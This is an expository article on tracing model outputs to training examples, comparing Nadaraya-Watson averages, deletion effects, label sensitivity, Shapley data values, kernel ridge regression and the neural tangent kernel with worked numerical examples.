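# Nadaraya-Watson averages and the tracing of a network's outputs to its training examples

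## The formula and three meanings of "traceable"

The Nadaraya-Watson estimator predicts a quantity by averaging past examples. To estimate the price of a flat, it averages the known sale prices of other flats and gives more weight to those that resemble the flat in question. Anyone who runs it can list what each past sale added to the estimate. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's AI systems, doesn't provide such a list. It turns an input into an output using millions or billions of numbers, none of which belongs to any one example. Some researchers argue that a trained network still predicts in much the same way as the estimator, so its outputs can be traced to the examples it learned from. Others argue that training destroys the link between outputs and examples.

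### The estimator

The method is named after two statisticians who published it independently in 1964. Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, studied how the estimate behaves as the number of observations grows without limit. Watson (1964) presented the method in *Smooth Regression Analysis*, published in the Indian statistics journal *Sankhyā*. Cleveland and Devlin (1988) trace the older idea of smoothing data locally to work on time series, where Macaulay in 1931 fitted polynomials to short stretches of evenly spaced data. They count Watson among those who extended it to regression, the prediction of one quantity from others.

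Suppose there are $n$ examples. Example $i$ has an input $x_i$ (the flat's size and location, say) and a target $y_i$ (its price). For a new input $x$, the query, the prediction is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,y_i,\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{K(x,x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}K(x,x_j)}.$$

The kernel $K$ scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K(x,x_i)=\exp(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2)$, which falls smoothly as the distance between the inputs grows. The scores are never negative, and dividing each by their total makes the weights sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the training targets.

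The formula can be justified as an estimate of the mean of $y$ among all cases with input $x$, which is the natural prediction at $x$. Computing this mean exactly requires the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$, which is unknown. The university course notes *Kernel regression estimation* estimate the distribution by centring a small bump of probability on each observed example. The mean of $y$ within each bump is that example's target, so the estimated mean at $x$ is the ratio above.

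A small case from the textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values* shows the arithmetic. One example has input 2 and target 10, another has input 5 and target 20, and the query is 4. With a Gaussian kernel in which $2h^2=1$, the similarities are $e^{-4}$ and $e^{-1}$, so the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95. The prediction is about 19.5, and nearly all of it comes from the second example.

The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. As $h$ shrinks towards zero, all the weight goes to the nearest example, and the prediction here would be 20. As $h$ grows, the weights even out and the prediction approaches the plain mean, 15. The same chapter fits 40 noisy points drawn from a curve on the interval from 0 to 5. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the fit follows the noise in single targets. At 2.0 it flattens out, and no example gets more than about twice an equal share of the weight.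 A bandwidth of 0.5 follows the true curve closely except near the ends. A statistician can choose $h$ by predicting each training target from the other examples and keeping the value that predicts best. With a Gaussian kernel, the nearest example ranks first at every bandwidth, but the bandwidth determines whether a prediction traces in effect to three examples or to the whole data set.

### Neural networks, briefly

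The examples that a model learns from make up its training set. Each pairs an input with a target, the answer the model ought to return; where the answer is a category, such as "dog", researchers usually call the target a label. A neural network computes its output by passing the input through layers of simple operations, and what these operations do depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. (Researchers also call the parameters "weights", which have nothing to do with the weights in an average.)

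Training starts from more or less random parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets, added up over the training set. The gradient of the loss says how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\epsilon\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

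where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\epsilon$ for the step size, often something like 0.001. Because the loss is a sum over examples, so is its gradient. Each step therefore adds together one small push from every example, or from every example in a random batch, and applies the total to parameters that all the examples share.

The numbers that a network's middle layers compute on the way to the output form its internal representation of the input. Two photographs of dogs may differ in almost every pixel and still have similar representations, because the network has learned to detect fur and ears. A statistician using the Nadaraya-Watson estimator normally fixes the measure of similarity in advance, whereas much of a network's measure is learned during training. Once trained, the network needs only its parameters to compute an output, while the estimator uses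 its training set for every query.

### Three questions about one output

Someone who asks which training examples produced an output may want the output broken down into parts. If the output is a sum with one term for each training example, each term is that example's contribution. In the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, the contribution is the example's weight times its target. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), which examines a network trained to recognise individual gorillas, treats such methods as separate from the more usual approach of asking what would have happened with different training data.

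That more usual approach concerns the deletion effect, which is the prediction with an example in the training set minus the prediction after removing it and retraining. Koh and Liang asked the question this way for modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Retraining once for every example takes far too much computation, so they used influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how the parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less in the loss. Work on language models still starts from the same idea. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes attribution as finding the examples whose removal would stop a model from showing a given behaviour.

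A third meaning is label sensitivity, which is how fast a prediction changes when one example stays in the training set but its target changes and the model is refitted. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) gives a way to compute this for networks without refitting. The result is a table with a row for each prediction and a column for each training target.

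Tracing an output to training data is different from citing a source. A chatbot can cite an encyclopedia article that supports its answer without having trained on that article. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls such citation "corroborative" attribution and calls tracing an output to training data "contributive" attribution.

The three quantities can disagree even in the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, where all of them are easy to compute. An example whose target is zero contributes zero, but it takes up part of the total weight and so dilutes the other targets, as *Queries, Keys, and Values* points out. Removing it redistributes its weight to the other examples and changes the prediction. Its label sensitivity is its weight, which may be large. An example whose target equals the prediction may supply most of the sum, yet removing it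 leaves the prediction unchanged, because the remaining examples average to the same value. Contributions also depend on where the scale has its zero. For example, converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin changes each example's share of the total but not its deletion effect or label sensitivity.

For models fitted by minimising a loss, Geertsema and Geertsema show that, to a first approximation, deleting an example has the same effect as moving its target to the value the fitted model already predicts for it. If the model predicts that target almost exactly, the target barely moves and the estimated effect of deletion is close to zero, though predictions elsewhere may still respond strongly to a new target value. The approximation is less reliable when an example largely determines its own fitted value. A model may fit an odd example well only because the example is there, and then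 deleting it can matter a good deal. The exact deletion formula for ordinary linear regression, which Geertsema and Geertsema take from Cook and Weisberg, corrects for this.

The difference has practical consequences in their housing example. The California Housing data set records the median house value in 20,640 census block groups, but lists every value above $500,000 as $500,001, so the 965 most expensive groups share one target. To see how a network's predictions would change if those values were 20% higher, Geertsema and Geertsema raised the targets and refitted the network. The predictions changed mostly around the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Label sensitivities, computed without the refit, reproduced that pattern, while influence functions predicted a smaller shift spread along the coast. Geertsema and Geertsema do not regard this as a defect in influence functions, which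 are designed to estimate the effect of changing an example's weight in the loss, not its target.

The meanings also diverge when training data is repeated. If a training set contains two copies of a document, removing either one may change almost nothing, because the other still teaches the same thing. Each copy then has a deletion effect near zero, although removing both could change the output a great deal. *Integrated Influence* (2025) objects to removing examples one at a time because this suppresses only what is unique to an example and leaves whatever it shares with the rest. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports tests on language models fine-tuned on invented facts, so that only known documents could have taught each fact. Existing attribution methods became consistently worse at finding those documents when the facts were repeated or when the data also contained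 distractors.

### Who wants to know

Different uses of tracing call for different quantities. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) mentions audits, legal compliance, revenue sharing and the search for mislabelled or deliberately poisoned data. Labelling errors are common because, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, developers often scrape data from the web and have non-experts or simple rules label it. An engineer needs the label sensitivity of a mislabelled example before correcting its label, or the deletion effect before removing the example. An auditor who suspects that a handful of documents caused a harmful answer probably also wants deletion effects, but for groups of documents, because deleting one document may change little if copies of it remain.

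Crediting data owners can mean paying them. OpenMined, a non-profit foundation that develops privacy-preserving software, compares the income they might earn from AI to musicians' royalties in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI Through Attribution-Based Control*. Dividing a payment requires shares that add up to a whole, which contributions do by definition but deletion effects generally don't. Data owners are also outside the company that trained the model, so what they can work out depends on how much the company discloses, as *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes.

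### Two opposed claims

There are two almost exactly opposite positions on whether a trained network permits any such tracing. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that a network's parameters are "effectively a superposition of the training examples", meaning that all the examples are stored on top of one another in the same set of numbers. Running the network then amounts to comparing the query with every stored example at once and returning a weighted sum. Domingos bases this on a theorem that the trained network can be written as a sum over its training examples, and concludes that networks are much easier to interpret than people had supposed. This account casts doubt on the usual view that deep networks succeed by discovering new representations of the data.

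OpenMined draws the opposite conclusion from the same addition. *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* calls it the addition problem and illustrates it with two sums, 1 + 6 = 7 and 2 + 5 = 7. Given only the 7, nobody can tell which numbers were added. Training adds in this way when it merges features, pools the gradients of many examples and updates the parameters, so OpenMined argues that it erases the sources. *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)*, also from OpenMined, says that current systems "mathematically delete information linking source and prediction". OpenMined proposes building models that keep knowledge from each source separate, so that data owners can decide which predictions their data supports and users can decide which sources to rely on. It concedes that the assumptions behind such models still need empirical testing.

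The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than OpenMined claims. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator also adds, and its output of 19.5 does not reveal its two terms either. It is traceable because whoever runs it still has the examples and can compute each term again. The addition problem therefore rules out tracing for someone who holds only a finished network, but it is a much weaker objection for a developer who has kept the training data and a record of the training run. OpenMined also applies the objection to influence functions, arguing that they are an attempt to recover information already lost, but those methods take the training set as an input and do not need to infer it from the parameters. OpenMined also objects to the amount of computation required, since the number of paths by which examples can affect parameters grows exponentially with the number of training steps. That rules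 out listing the paths one by one, but not computing their total. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for gradients, sums over exponentially many paths through a network without listing any of them.

The two sums also raise a difficulty for Domingos. Just as 7 is both 1 + 6 and 2 + 5, an output can be split into one term per training example in more than one way. Finding a sum that gives the right output therefore doesn't by itself show that its terms measure what each example did.

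## What the weighted average guarantees

Many different sets of terms add up to the same output, so a sum that comes out right doesn't yet say much about the examples in it. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator offers more than a correct sum because it meets, or can meet, five conditions:

- Completeness: nothing enters the prediction except the weighted sum of training targets.
- Averaging: the weights are non-negative and sum to one.
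- Pairwise weights: an example's weight before normalisation depends only on that example and the query.
- Label-free weights: the weights stay the same when training targets change.
- Locality: most of the weight falls on a few examples similar to the query.

If a statistician fixes the kernel, including its bandwidth, before looking at any targets, every condition except locality holds automatically. Completeness and averaging follow from the formula, and each similarity $K(x,x_i)$ involves the query and one example but no target. Locality depends on the bandwidth and on how the data are distributed around the query.

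### What each condition supports

Completeness means that the training examples' contributions add up to the whole output. If a model started from a default guess and then corrected it, part of its output would not be attributed to any example. Because the output is a weighted average of the targets, the weights can reasonably be read as shares, and the output stays between the smallest and largest target.

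Many sets of weights can satisfy these two conditions. If three examples have targets 0, 2 and 8 and the output is 4.5, then weights of about 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 give the right answer, but so do weights of about 0.44, 0 and 0.56. Requiring label-free weights leaves at most one set, because the same weights must then give the right output whatever the targets are. If one example's target is set to 1 and all the others to 0, the output is that example's weight, and repeating this for each example determines all the weights. For the estimator, this resolves the difficulty with 1 + 6 and 2 + 5.

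When the weights don't depend on the labels, changing $y_i$ by $\delta$ changes the output by $w_i\delta$, so the label sensitivity is exactly $w_i$, however large $\delta$ is. Statisticians use the same quantity to measure how flexible a method is. As Carnegie Mellon University's *Degrees of Freedom* (2014) explains, the degrees of freedom of a linear smoother are the sum of the weights that each training example gets in the prediction at its own input. A plain mean of all targets has one degree of freedom, an average of the $k$ nearest examples has $n/k$, and a rule that returns every training target unchanged has $n$.

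Deletion effects depend on pairwise weights. Deleting example $i$ takes $K(x,x_i)\,y_i$ out of the numerator and $K(x,x_i)$ out of the denominator, and it leaves every other similarity alone. Dividing both by the original total gives the prediction without the example, and subtracting that from $f$ gives the deletion effect:

$$f_{-i}=\frac{f-w_iy_i}{1-w_i},\qquad f-f_{-i}=\frac{w_i\,(y_i-f)}{1-w_i}.$$

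The course notes *3.4 Bandwidth selection* state the same rule in terms of weights. When example $i$ is removed, each remaining weight $w_j$ becomes $w_j/(1-w_i)$, with no refitting. The prediction changes by the distance between the example's target and the original prediction, multiplied by a factor that is close to $w_i$ for small weights and grows without limit as the weight approaches one. The formula also works for a group of examples, with the group's total weight in place of $w_i$ and its weighted mean target in place of $y_i$.

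### A worked example

Take three examples, A, B and C, with inputs 0, 1 and 3 and targets 0, 2 and 8. The kernel is $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two inputs, and the query is 2. The similarities are $e^{-2}$ for A and $e^{-1/2}$ for both B and C, and the output is 4.50.

| Example | Target | Weight (= label sensitivity) | Contribution | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.50 |
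| B | 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 | −2.04 |
| C | 8 | 0.45 | 3.60 | 2.86 |

C contributes 3.60, but deleting it lowers the output by only 2.86, because A and B take over its weight. A contributes nothing, yet deleting it raises the output to 5.00. B is perhaps the most misleading case, because its contribution is positive but including it lowers the estimate by 2.04. Someone asking why the estimate is so high might wrongly give B some of the credit.

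Shifting the zero of the target scale, as when converting Celsius to kelvin, can change the contributions substantially. With 10 added to every target, the output becomes 14.50, A's contribution rises from 0 to 1.00, and C's share of the total falls from 80% to 56%. The deletion effects do not change because their formula contains only the difference $y_i-f$. One could measure all targets from a baseline, such as their mean, before splitting the output, but someone would have to choose that baseline.

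Without pairwise weights, the deletion formula can fail on the same data. Suppose the method averages the two nearest examples, B and C, and predicts 5. Removing C makes A the second neighbour and lowers the prediction to 1, whereas the deletion formula would give 2. The results differ because removing C gives weight to A, which previously had none.

The deletion formula also fails for local linear regression, but for a different reason. This method fits a straight line near the query instead of a constant, and each example's weight depends on where the others lie, as *3.2 Kernel regression estimation* shows. With all three examples, it predicts 5.07. Without C, it runs a line through A and B and predicts 4, equivalent to a weight of −1 on A and 2 on B. The deletion formula would have given 1.69. The weights in both methods still don't depend on the labels, so it is easy to read off how sensitive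 a prediction is to each label, but not how deleting an example would change it.

### Duplicates and Shapley values

Adding a second copy of C raises the output to 5.58, and each copy contributes 2.48. Deleting one copy lowers the output by 1.09, but deleting both lowers it by 3.95, far more than twice as much. With ten copies, deleting one changes the output by 0.07 and deleting all ten changes it by 5.67. Near-duplicates behave almost the same way because they have almost the same weights and targets.

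Neural networks show the same pattern. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, trained image classifiers on random subsets of a data set that contained poisoned examples. For one poisoned test image, removing up to half of the data at random left the classifier's score for the wrong label unchanged. The score was zero for very small subsets, so some examples must have caused the error. Lin and colleagues therefore average an example's effect over random subsets of many sizes, including small ones that are likely to exclude its near-duplicates.

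If every subset size is equally likely, this average is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a jointly earned sum among players. An equivalent method is to add the examples one at a time, record how much each changes the result, and average over all possible orders. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) uses the Shapley value because it is the only division with these four properties. The values add up to the total, interchangeable examples get equal values, and an example that never changes anything gets zero. When there are several results, an example's values for each result also add up to its value for their sum.

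For the output of 4.50 above, the Shapley values are −0.47 for A, −0.24 for B and 5.21 for C. Like the contributions, they add up to the output, but like the deletion effects, they are negative for A and B. They are therefore a second exact division of the output, and they differ from the first even in sign. They also depend on a convention, because the calculation starts from a model with no examples, and these values assume that such a model predicts 0. If it predicts the mean target instead, the values are −1.58, −1.35 and 4.10, and they add up to the difference between the prediction and that mean.

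Computing Shapley values directly means evaluating the model on all $2^N$ subsets of $N$ examples, which is hopeless for any real data set. Jia and colleagues found a shortcut for predictors that average the $K$ nearest examples without weighting them. They score a classifier on a test input by the share of the $K$ neighbours that have the correct label, so the values measure how much each example helps to get a known answer right. The shortcut works because a new example can affect a full set of neighbours only by pushing out the $K$-th. Order the examples from nearest to farthest, and let $c_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the correct label and 0 otherwise. The farthest example has value $s_N=c_N/N$, and the others follow one by one:

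$$s_i=s_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

Almost all the work lies in sorting the examples by distance, so the time grows only as $N\log N$.

Suppose $K=1$ and there are three examples, of which only the nearest has the wrong label. The nearest gets −2/3 and the two farther examples get 1/3 each. These values add up to zero, which is the classifier's score. The farther examples get credit even though they took no part in the prediction, because they would have given the right answer if the nearest one had been missing. That may be a fair way to divide revenue among data owners, but it seems less suitable for explaining one particular output, since most of the training sets included in the average never existed.

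Later work changed the score and then the weights. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, proposed a score that better reflects how well the predictor performs. It takes no longer to compute and was better at finding mislabelled examples on most of their data sets.

Exact Shapley values are much harder to compute when the neighbours are weighted. The method of Jia and colleagues takes time that grows as $N^K$, which is already impractical at $K=5$. In *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024) attribute the difficulty to dividing by the total weight. In the unweighted case, adding an example can change the score by only a few possible amounts, so one can count the subsets that give each amount. When the total weight differs between subsets, hardly any two subsets give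 the same change. Wang and colleagues avoided the division by scoring only whether the predicted class is correct and by rounding the weights to a grid. Their algorithm takes time quadratic in $N$.

Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, showed that the division is manageable. A subset affects the prediction only through the total weight of its neighbours, $A$, and their total weighted target. If the targets are measured relative to the correct answer and $R$ is their weighted total, the squared error is $R^2/A^2$. For subsets with the same $A$, one can therefore add the values of $R^2$ and divide once. In their example, four pairs of examples have a total weight of 3 and values of $R^2$ equal to 0, 25, 16 and 1, so their squared errors sum to 42/9. When the weights lie on a grid, $A$ has few possible values, and the running time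 is linear in $N$ once the examples are sorted by distance. With 100,000 examples and $K=5$, one query takes 8.5 seconds.

Kernel weights don't lie on a grid, and rounding them to eight levels changed the ranking of the examples somewhat. For unrounded weights, Lyu and Peng compute the values to any chosen tolerance by writing $1/A^2$ as an integral of terms that split into one factor per neighbour. Setting $K=N$ covers the full Nadaraya-Watson average, with computation that grows roughly with the square of $N$. The exact values can't all be computed this efficiently, because in this case some of them take exponentially many binary digits to write down.

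The usual alternative is to sample random orders. Given the same computing time, the sampled ranking's agreement with the exact one fell from 0.93 at 150 examples to 0.34 at 100,000, with ten test inputs, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. But sampling did just as well at finding targets that Lyu and Peng had deliberately shifted, so the extra precision matters mainly when someone needs the ranking itself. Practitioners often apply these methods to features taken from a neural network, using the nearest-neighbour predictor as a stand-in for the network, so values that are exact for the predictor can still be wrong for the network.

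### Why locality fails in high dimension

When inputs consist of many numbers, there may be no bandwidth that gives a short list of similar examples. Suppose each input has 1,000 independent coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution. The squared distances from a typical query to the examples average about 2,000, with a standard deviation of only about 77, so the distances are almost equal relative to their average. Jia and colleagues measure this with the ratio of the average distance to the distance to the $K$-th neighbour. The closer the ratio is to one, the harder it is to pick out the true neighbours.

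The Gaussian kernel, however, depends on absolute differences. At a bandwidth of 1, an example whose squared distance is one standard deviation smaller than another's gets more than $10^{16}$ times the weight, and nearly all the weight falls on the nearest example. If the bandwidth is large enough to match the typical distance ($2h^2=2{,}000$), the nearer example gets only about 4% more weight, and the prediction is close to the plain mean of all targets. At bandwidths in between, the estimator can give substantial weight to a handful of examples, but they are hardly more similar to the query than the rest.

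Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Nadaraya–Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model*, worked out where the switch happens, using methods from statistical physics. They assume that the inputs lie uniformly on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, that there are $n=e^{\alpha d}$ of them, and that the similarity of two inputs is $e^{\beta\langle x,x_i\rangle}$, so that a larger $\beta$ means a narrower kernel. The threshold is

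$$\beta_c=e^{2\alpha}\sqrt{1-e^{-2\alpha}}.$$

Below it, exponentially many examples share the weight. Above it, the weight condenses onto a few.

The few examples that carry the weight needn't be similar to the query. Above the threshold, their cosine similarity to it is about $\sqrt{1-e^{-2\alpha}}$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the largest simulations, $d$ was 200 and $\alpha$ was 0.1, which means about 485 million examples, and the formula gives a similarity of 0.43. Reaching 0.9 in 200 dimensions would take roughly $10^{72}$ examples. When the similarity is 0.43 and the true function depends on how strongly the input points in some hidden direction, the estimator returns the function's value at 0.43 times the true strength.

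Real photographs and texts cluster far more than random points on a sphere, so this model is pessimistic. But the estimator also does badly in some practical high-dimensional problems. *Drift Estimation for Stochastic Differential Equations with Denoising Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that it did worse than all the main baselines in a test of estimating the average direction in which a random process moves. Kernel ridge regression, which also outputs a weighted sum of targets, can learn some functions from far fewer examples, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the estimator's poor results.

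Checking for locality on the training data can be misleading. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan find that for a narrow enough kernel, a training input's similarity to itself outweighs its similarity to all other examples combined. The estimator then returns that example's own target, so each training prediction traces to one example. On a new input, the same estimator may rely on examples that have little to do with that input.

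### When the targets choose the bandwidth

So far the bandwidth was fixed in advance. In practice, statisticians usually choose it by the prediction test described earlier, known as cross-validation. The deletion formula makes this cheap. As *3.4 Bandwidth selection* shows, the score to minimise is

$$\mathrm{CV}(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{y_i-f(x_i)}{1-w_i(x_i)}\right)^2.$$

The targets appear in this score, so they help determine $h$, which affects every weight. The weights are therefore not strictly label-free.

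With A, B and C, cross-validation picks a bandwidth of about 0.87, and the prediction at the query is 4.67. Changing C's target from 8 to 4 moves the chosen bandwidth to about 1.02. A's weight rises from 6.5% to 10.5%, although neither A nor the query has changed. The prediction falls to 2.68, while with the old bandwidth it would have fallen to 2.80. The full label sensitivity therefore has a second term:

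$$\frac{df}{dy_i}=w_i+\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{dy_i}.$$

Deletion effects change for the same reason, if retraining includes choosing the bandwidth again.

Tibshirani and Rosset (2016), in *Excess Optimism*, studied this second term for methods tuned with a different criterion, which adds a penalty for degrees of freedom to the training error. They added up the extra sensitivity of each training prediction to its own target and averaged the sum over random noise. This average is at most 2 degrees of freedom for a family of estimators that shrink all predictions towards zero. For a choice among nested regression models, each containing all the variables of the one before, it is below 10 when the data are pure noise, however many models there are.

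Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021), in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*, found a missing term in part of that analysis, but their corrected bounds preserve its main conclusions and extend them to all linear smoothers, including nearest-neighbour averages. The extra sensitivity grows at most roughly with the square root of the best achievable error (in units of the noise) times the logarithm of the number of candidate settings. It is therefore small compared with that error unless the error is very small or the number of candidates is very large.

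That is reassuring for a bandwidth, but the bounds apply to a total over the training set, so a single example could still have a large effect on a particular query. Tibshirani and Rosset also point out that a tuned fit can jump. If the statistician picks $h$ from a list, most small changes to a target don't affect the choice, and the label sensitivity is just $w_i$. Occasionally a small change leads to a different bandwidth being selected, and the prediction moves abruptly. The simple formulas still apply if the statistician holds $h$ at its chosen value and reports effects as conditional on that value. This is reasonable for one tuned number, but much less so for a kernel that a network has learned from the targets.

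## Kernel ridge regression and infinitely wide networks

Kernel ridge regression uses a fixed kernel and outputs a weighted sum of training targets, but it is not a Nadaraya-Watson estimator. Of the five conditions, it guarantees only completeness and label-free weights. It matters for neural networks because an infinitely wide network, trained in a particular way, makes almost the same predictions.

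### The ridge formula and the representer theorem

Kernel ridge regression chooses the function $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2.$$

The first part measures how badly $f$ fits the training targets. The second penalises functions that vary a lot. The kernel determines what counts as variation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, review the many methods of this type. They all need a positive definite kernel, meaning that $K(x,x')$ is the dot product of two possibly infinite lists of features, $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(x')$. A Nadaraya-Watson average instead needs similarities that are never negative. The Gaussian kernel meets both requirements.

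The search runs over infinitely many functions, but the representer theorem guarantees that a solution has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

To see why, split any candidate function into a part built from the kernels centred on the training inputs and a part orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal part is zero at every training input, so it can't improve the fit, but it adds to the penalty. The best function therefore has no orthogonal part. This argument doesn't depend on the squared error, and *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) extended the result to any measure of training error and any penalty that strictly increases with the norm.

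With squared error, the coefficients are $\alpha=(\mathbf K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, where $\mathbf K$ is the table of similarities between training examples. If $\mathbf k(x)$ is the list of their similarities to the query, the prediction is

$$f(x)=\mathbf k(x)^{\top}(\mathbf K+\lambda I)^{-1}y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)\,y_i,\qquad w(x)=(\mathbf K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf k(x).$$

No target appears in the weights, so kernel ridge regression is a linear smoother, and $w_i$ is again the exact label sensitivity. (If the targets help to choose $\lambda$, the earlier caveat about a tuned bandwidth applies here too.)

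Averaging and pairwise weights fail because of the inverse matrix. The weights are also the solution to a small fitting problem of their own: they minimise

$$\Bigl\|\varphi(x)-\sum_i w_i\,\varphi(x_i)\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_i w_i^2.$$

The method approximates the query's features with a weighted sum of the examples' features. Each example's weight depends on what the other examples already contribute, and some weights may be negative.

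### The three examples again

Suppose again that A, B and C have inputs 0, 1 and 3 and targets 0, 2 and 8, with the same Gaussian kernel. With $\lambda=0$, the fitted curve passes through all three targets. Its prediction at the query 2 is 5.55, while the Nadaraya-Watson average is 4.50.

| Example | Weight, Nadaraya-Watson | Weight, kernel ridge | Deletion effect, Nadaraya-Watson | Deletion effect, kernel ridge |
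|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −0.31 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.73 | −2.04 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.51 | 2.86 | 3.89 |

A's weight is negative because B resembles A much more than the query does. B's weight of 0.73 contributes 0.44 to the similarity to A, but the query's similarity to A is only 0.14. A's weight of −0.31 roughly cancels the difference. If A is removed, this correction is no longer needed, and B and C get 0.53 each. Removing A from a Nadaraya-Watson average would not change the ratio of B's weight to C's.

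The deletion effects of A and B have opposite signs under the two methods, although the data and the kernel are identical. A different deletion formula explains this. Write $f_{-i}$ for the prediction function fitted without example $i$. If example $i$ had the target $f_{-i}(x_i)$, adding it would change nothing, since the other examples already imply that value. Its real target differs from this by $y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)$, and the prediction is linear in the targets, so

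$$f(x)-f_{-i}(x)=w_i(x)\,\bigl(y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)\bigr).$$

This is exact and needs no refitting, because the bracket equals $\alpha_i$ divided by the $i$-th diagonal entry of $(\mathbf K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The Nadaraya-Watson formula has the same form, except that it compares the target with $f_{-i}(x)$, the prediction at the query, whereas kernel ridge regression compares it with the prediction at the example's own input. Without A, the model predicts 0.65 at input 0, where A's target is 0. Because the weight is negative, including A raises the prediction at the query by 0.20. Intuitively, a low value at 0 makes the curve climb more steeply towards 8.

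### What a negative weight means for credit

A negative weight means that raising the example's target lowers the prediction, not that the example made the prediction worse. A's low target helps show how steeply the function rises, so including A may well make the prediction at 2 more accurate.

This makes it hard to read contributions as shares. Adding 10 to every target changes the contributions to −3.10, 8.71 and 9.21, which total 14.81. A's share is then −21% and B and C have a combined 121%, so a scheme that paid data owners in proportion to their shares would require A's owner to pay.

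The total has risen by only 9.27, because the weights sum to 0.93. The penalty pulls the function towards zero, so zero acts as a default guess that doesn't come from any example. The shift also changes the effect of deleting A from 0.20 to −1.21, whereas in a Nadaraya-Watson average a shift can't change a deletion effect. Adding an unpenalised constant to the model makes the weights sum to one, which fixes this, but some weights can still be negative.

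The representer theorem gives a second way to split the same output. Its terms, $\alpha_iK(x,x_i)$, are −0.14 for A, 0.96 for B and 4.73 for C, while the contributions, $w_iy_i$, are 0, 1.45 and 4.09. Both sets add up to 5.55. But each $\alpha_i$ depends on all the targets, so a representer term, unlike a contribution, doesn't show how the output would respond to a change in one label. Under another loss, such as the cross-entropy that developers commonly use to train classifiers, the output is still a sum of representer terms, but there are generally no label-free weights $w_i$.

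### Fewer examples, less like an average

Giving up averaging can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. According to Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, the number grows exponentially with the dimension of the input for the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, but may grow only polynomially for kernel ridge regression, depending on the function. Following earlier work, they call the Nadaraya-Watson estimator a "direct" smoother and kernel ridge regression an estimate of an inverse model.

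A linear function shows how large the gap can be. With a plain dot-product kernel, noise-free targets and $\lambda=0$, kernel ridge regression recovers any linear function of 200 inputs exactly from 200 independent examples. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator in the earlier simulations had about 485 million examples in the same number of dimensions, yet its neighbours were so far from the query that it would shrink a linear function to 0.43 times its true value. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan point out that dividing the output by the shrinkage factor undoes this, but the weights then sum to about 2.3, so the result is no longer an average. Non-negative weights that sum to one can't extrapolate, which a good prediction has to do when no example is close to the query.

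A model with more parameters than examples can still be a linear smoother. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) studies linear regression with more features than examples, where infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the targets perfectly. The usual choice is the shortest one, and its predictions are those of kernel ridge regression with $\lambda=0$ and the dot product of the features as the kernel. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the $n$ targets, however many features there are. The paper also treats decision trees and boosting as smoothers, but standard trees use the targets to decide where to split the data, so their weights aren't label-free.

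### The tangent kernel

A neural network isn't linear in its parameters, but a small training step is nearly so. For squared error, gradient descent moves the parameters by a sum of the gradients $\nabla f(x_i)$, each multiplied by that example's current error. To a first approximation, and up to a constant factor, the output at any input $x$ changes by

$$\Delta f(x)\approx\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Theta(x,x_i)\,\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

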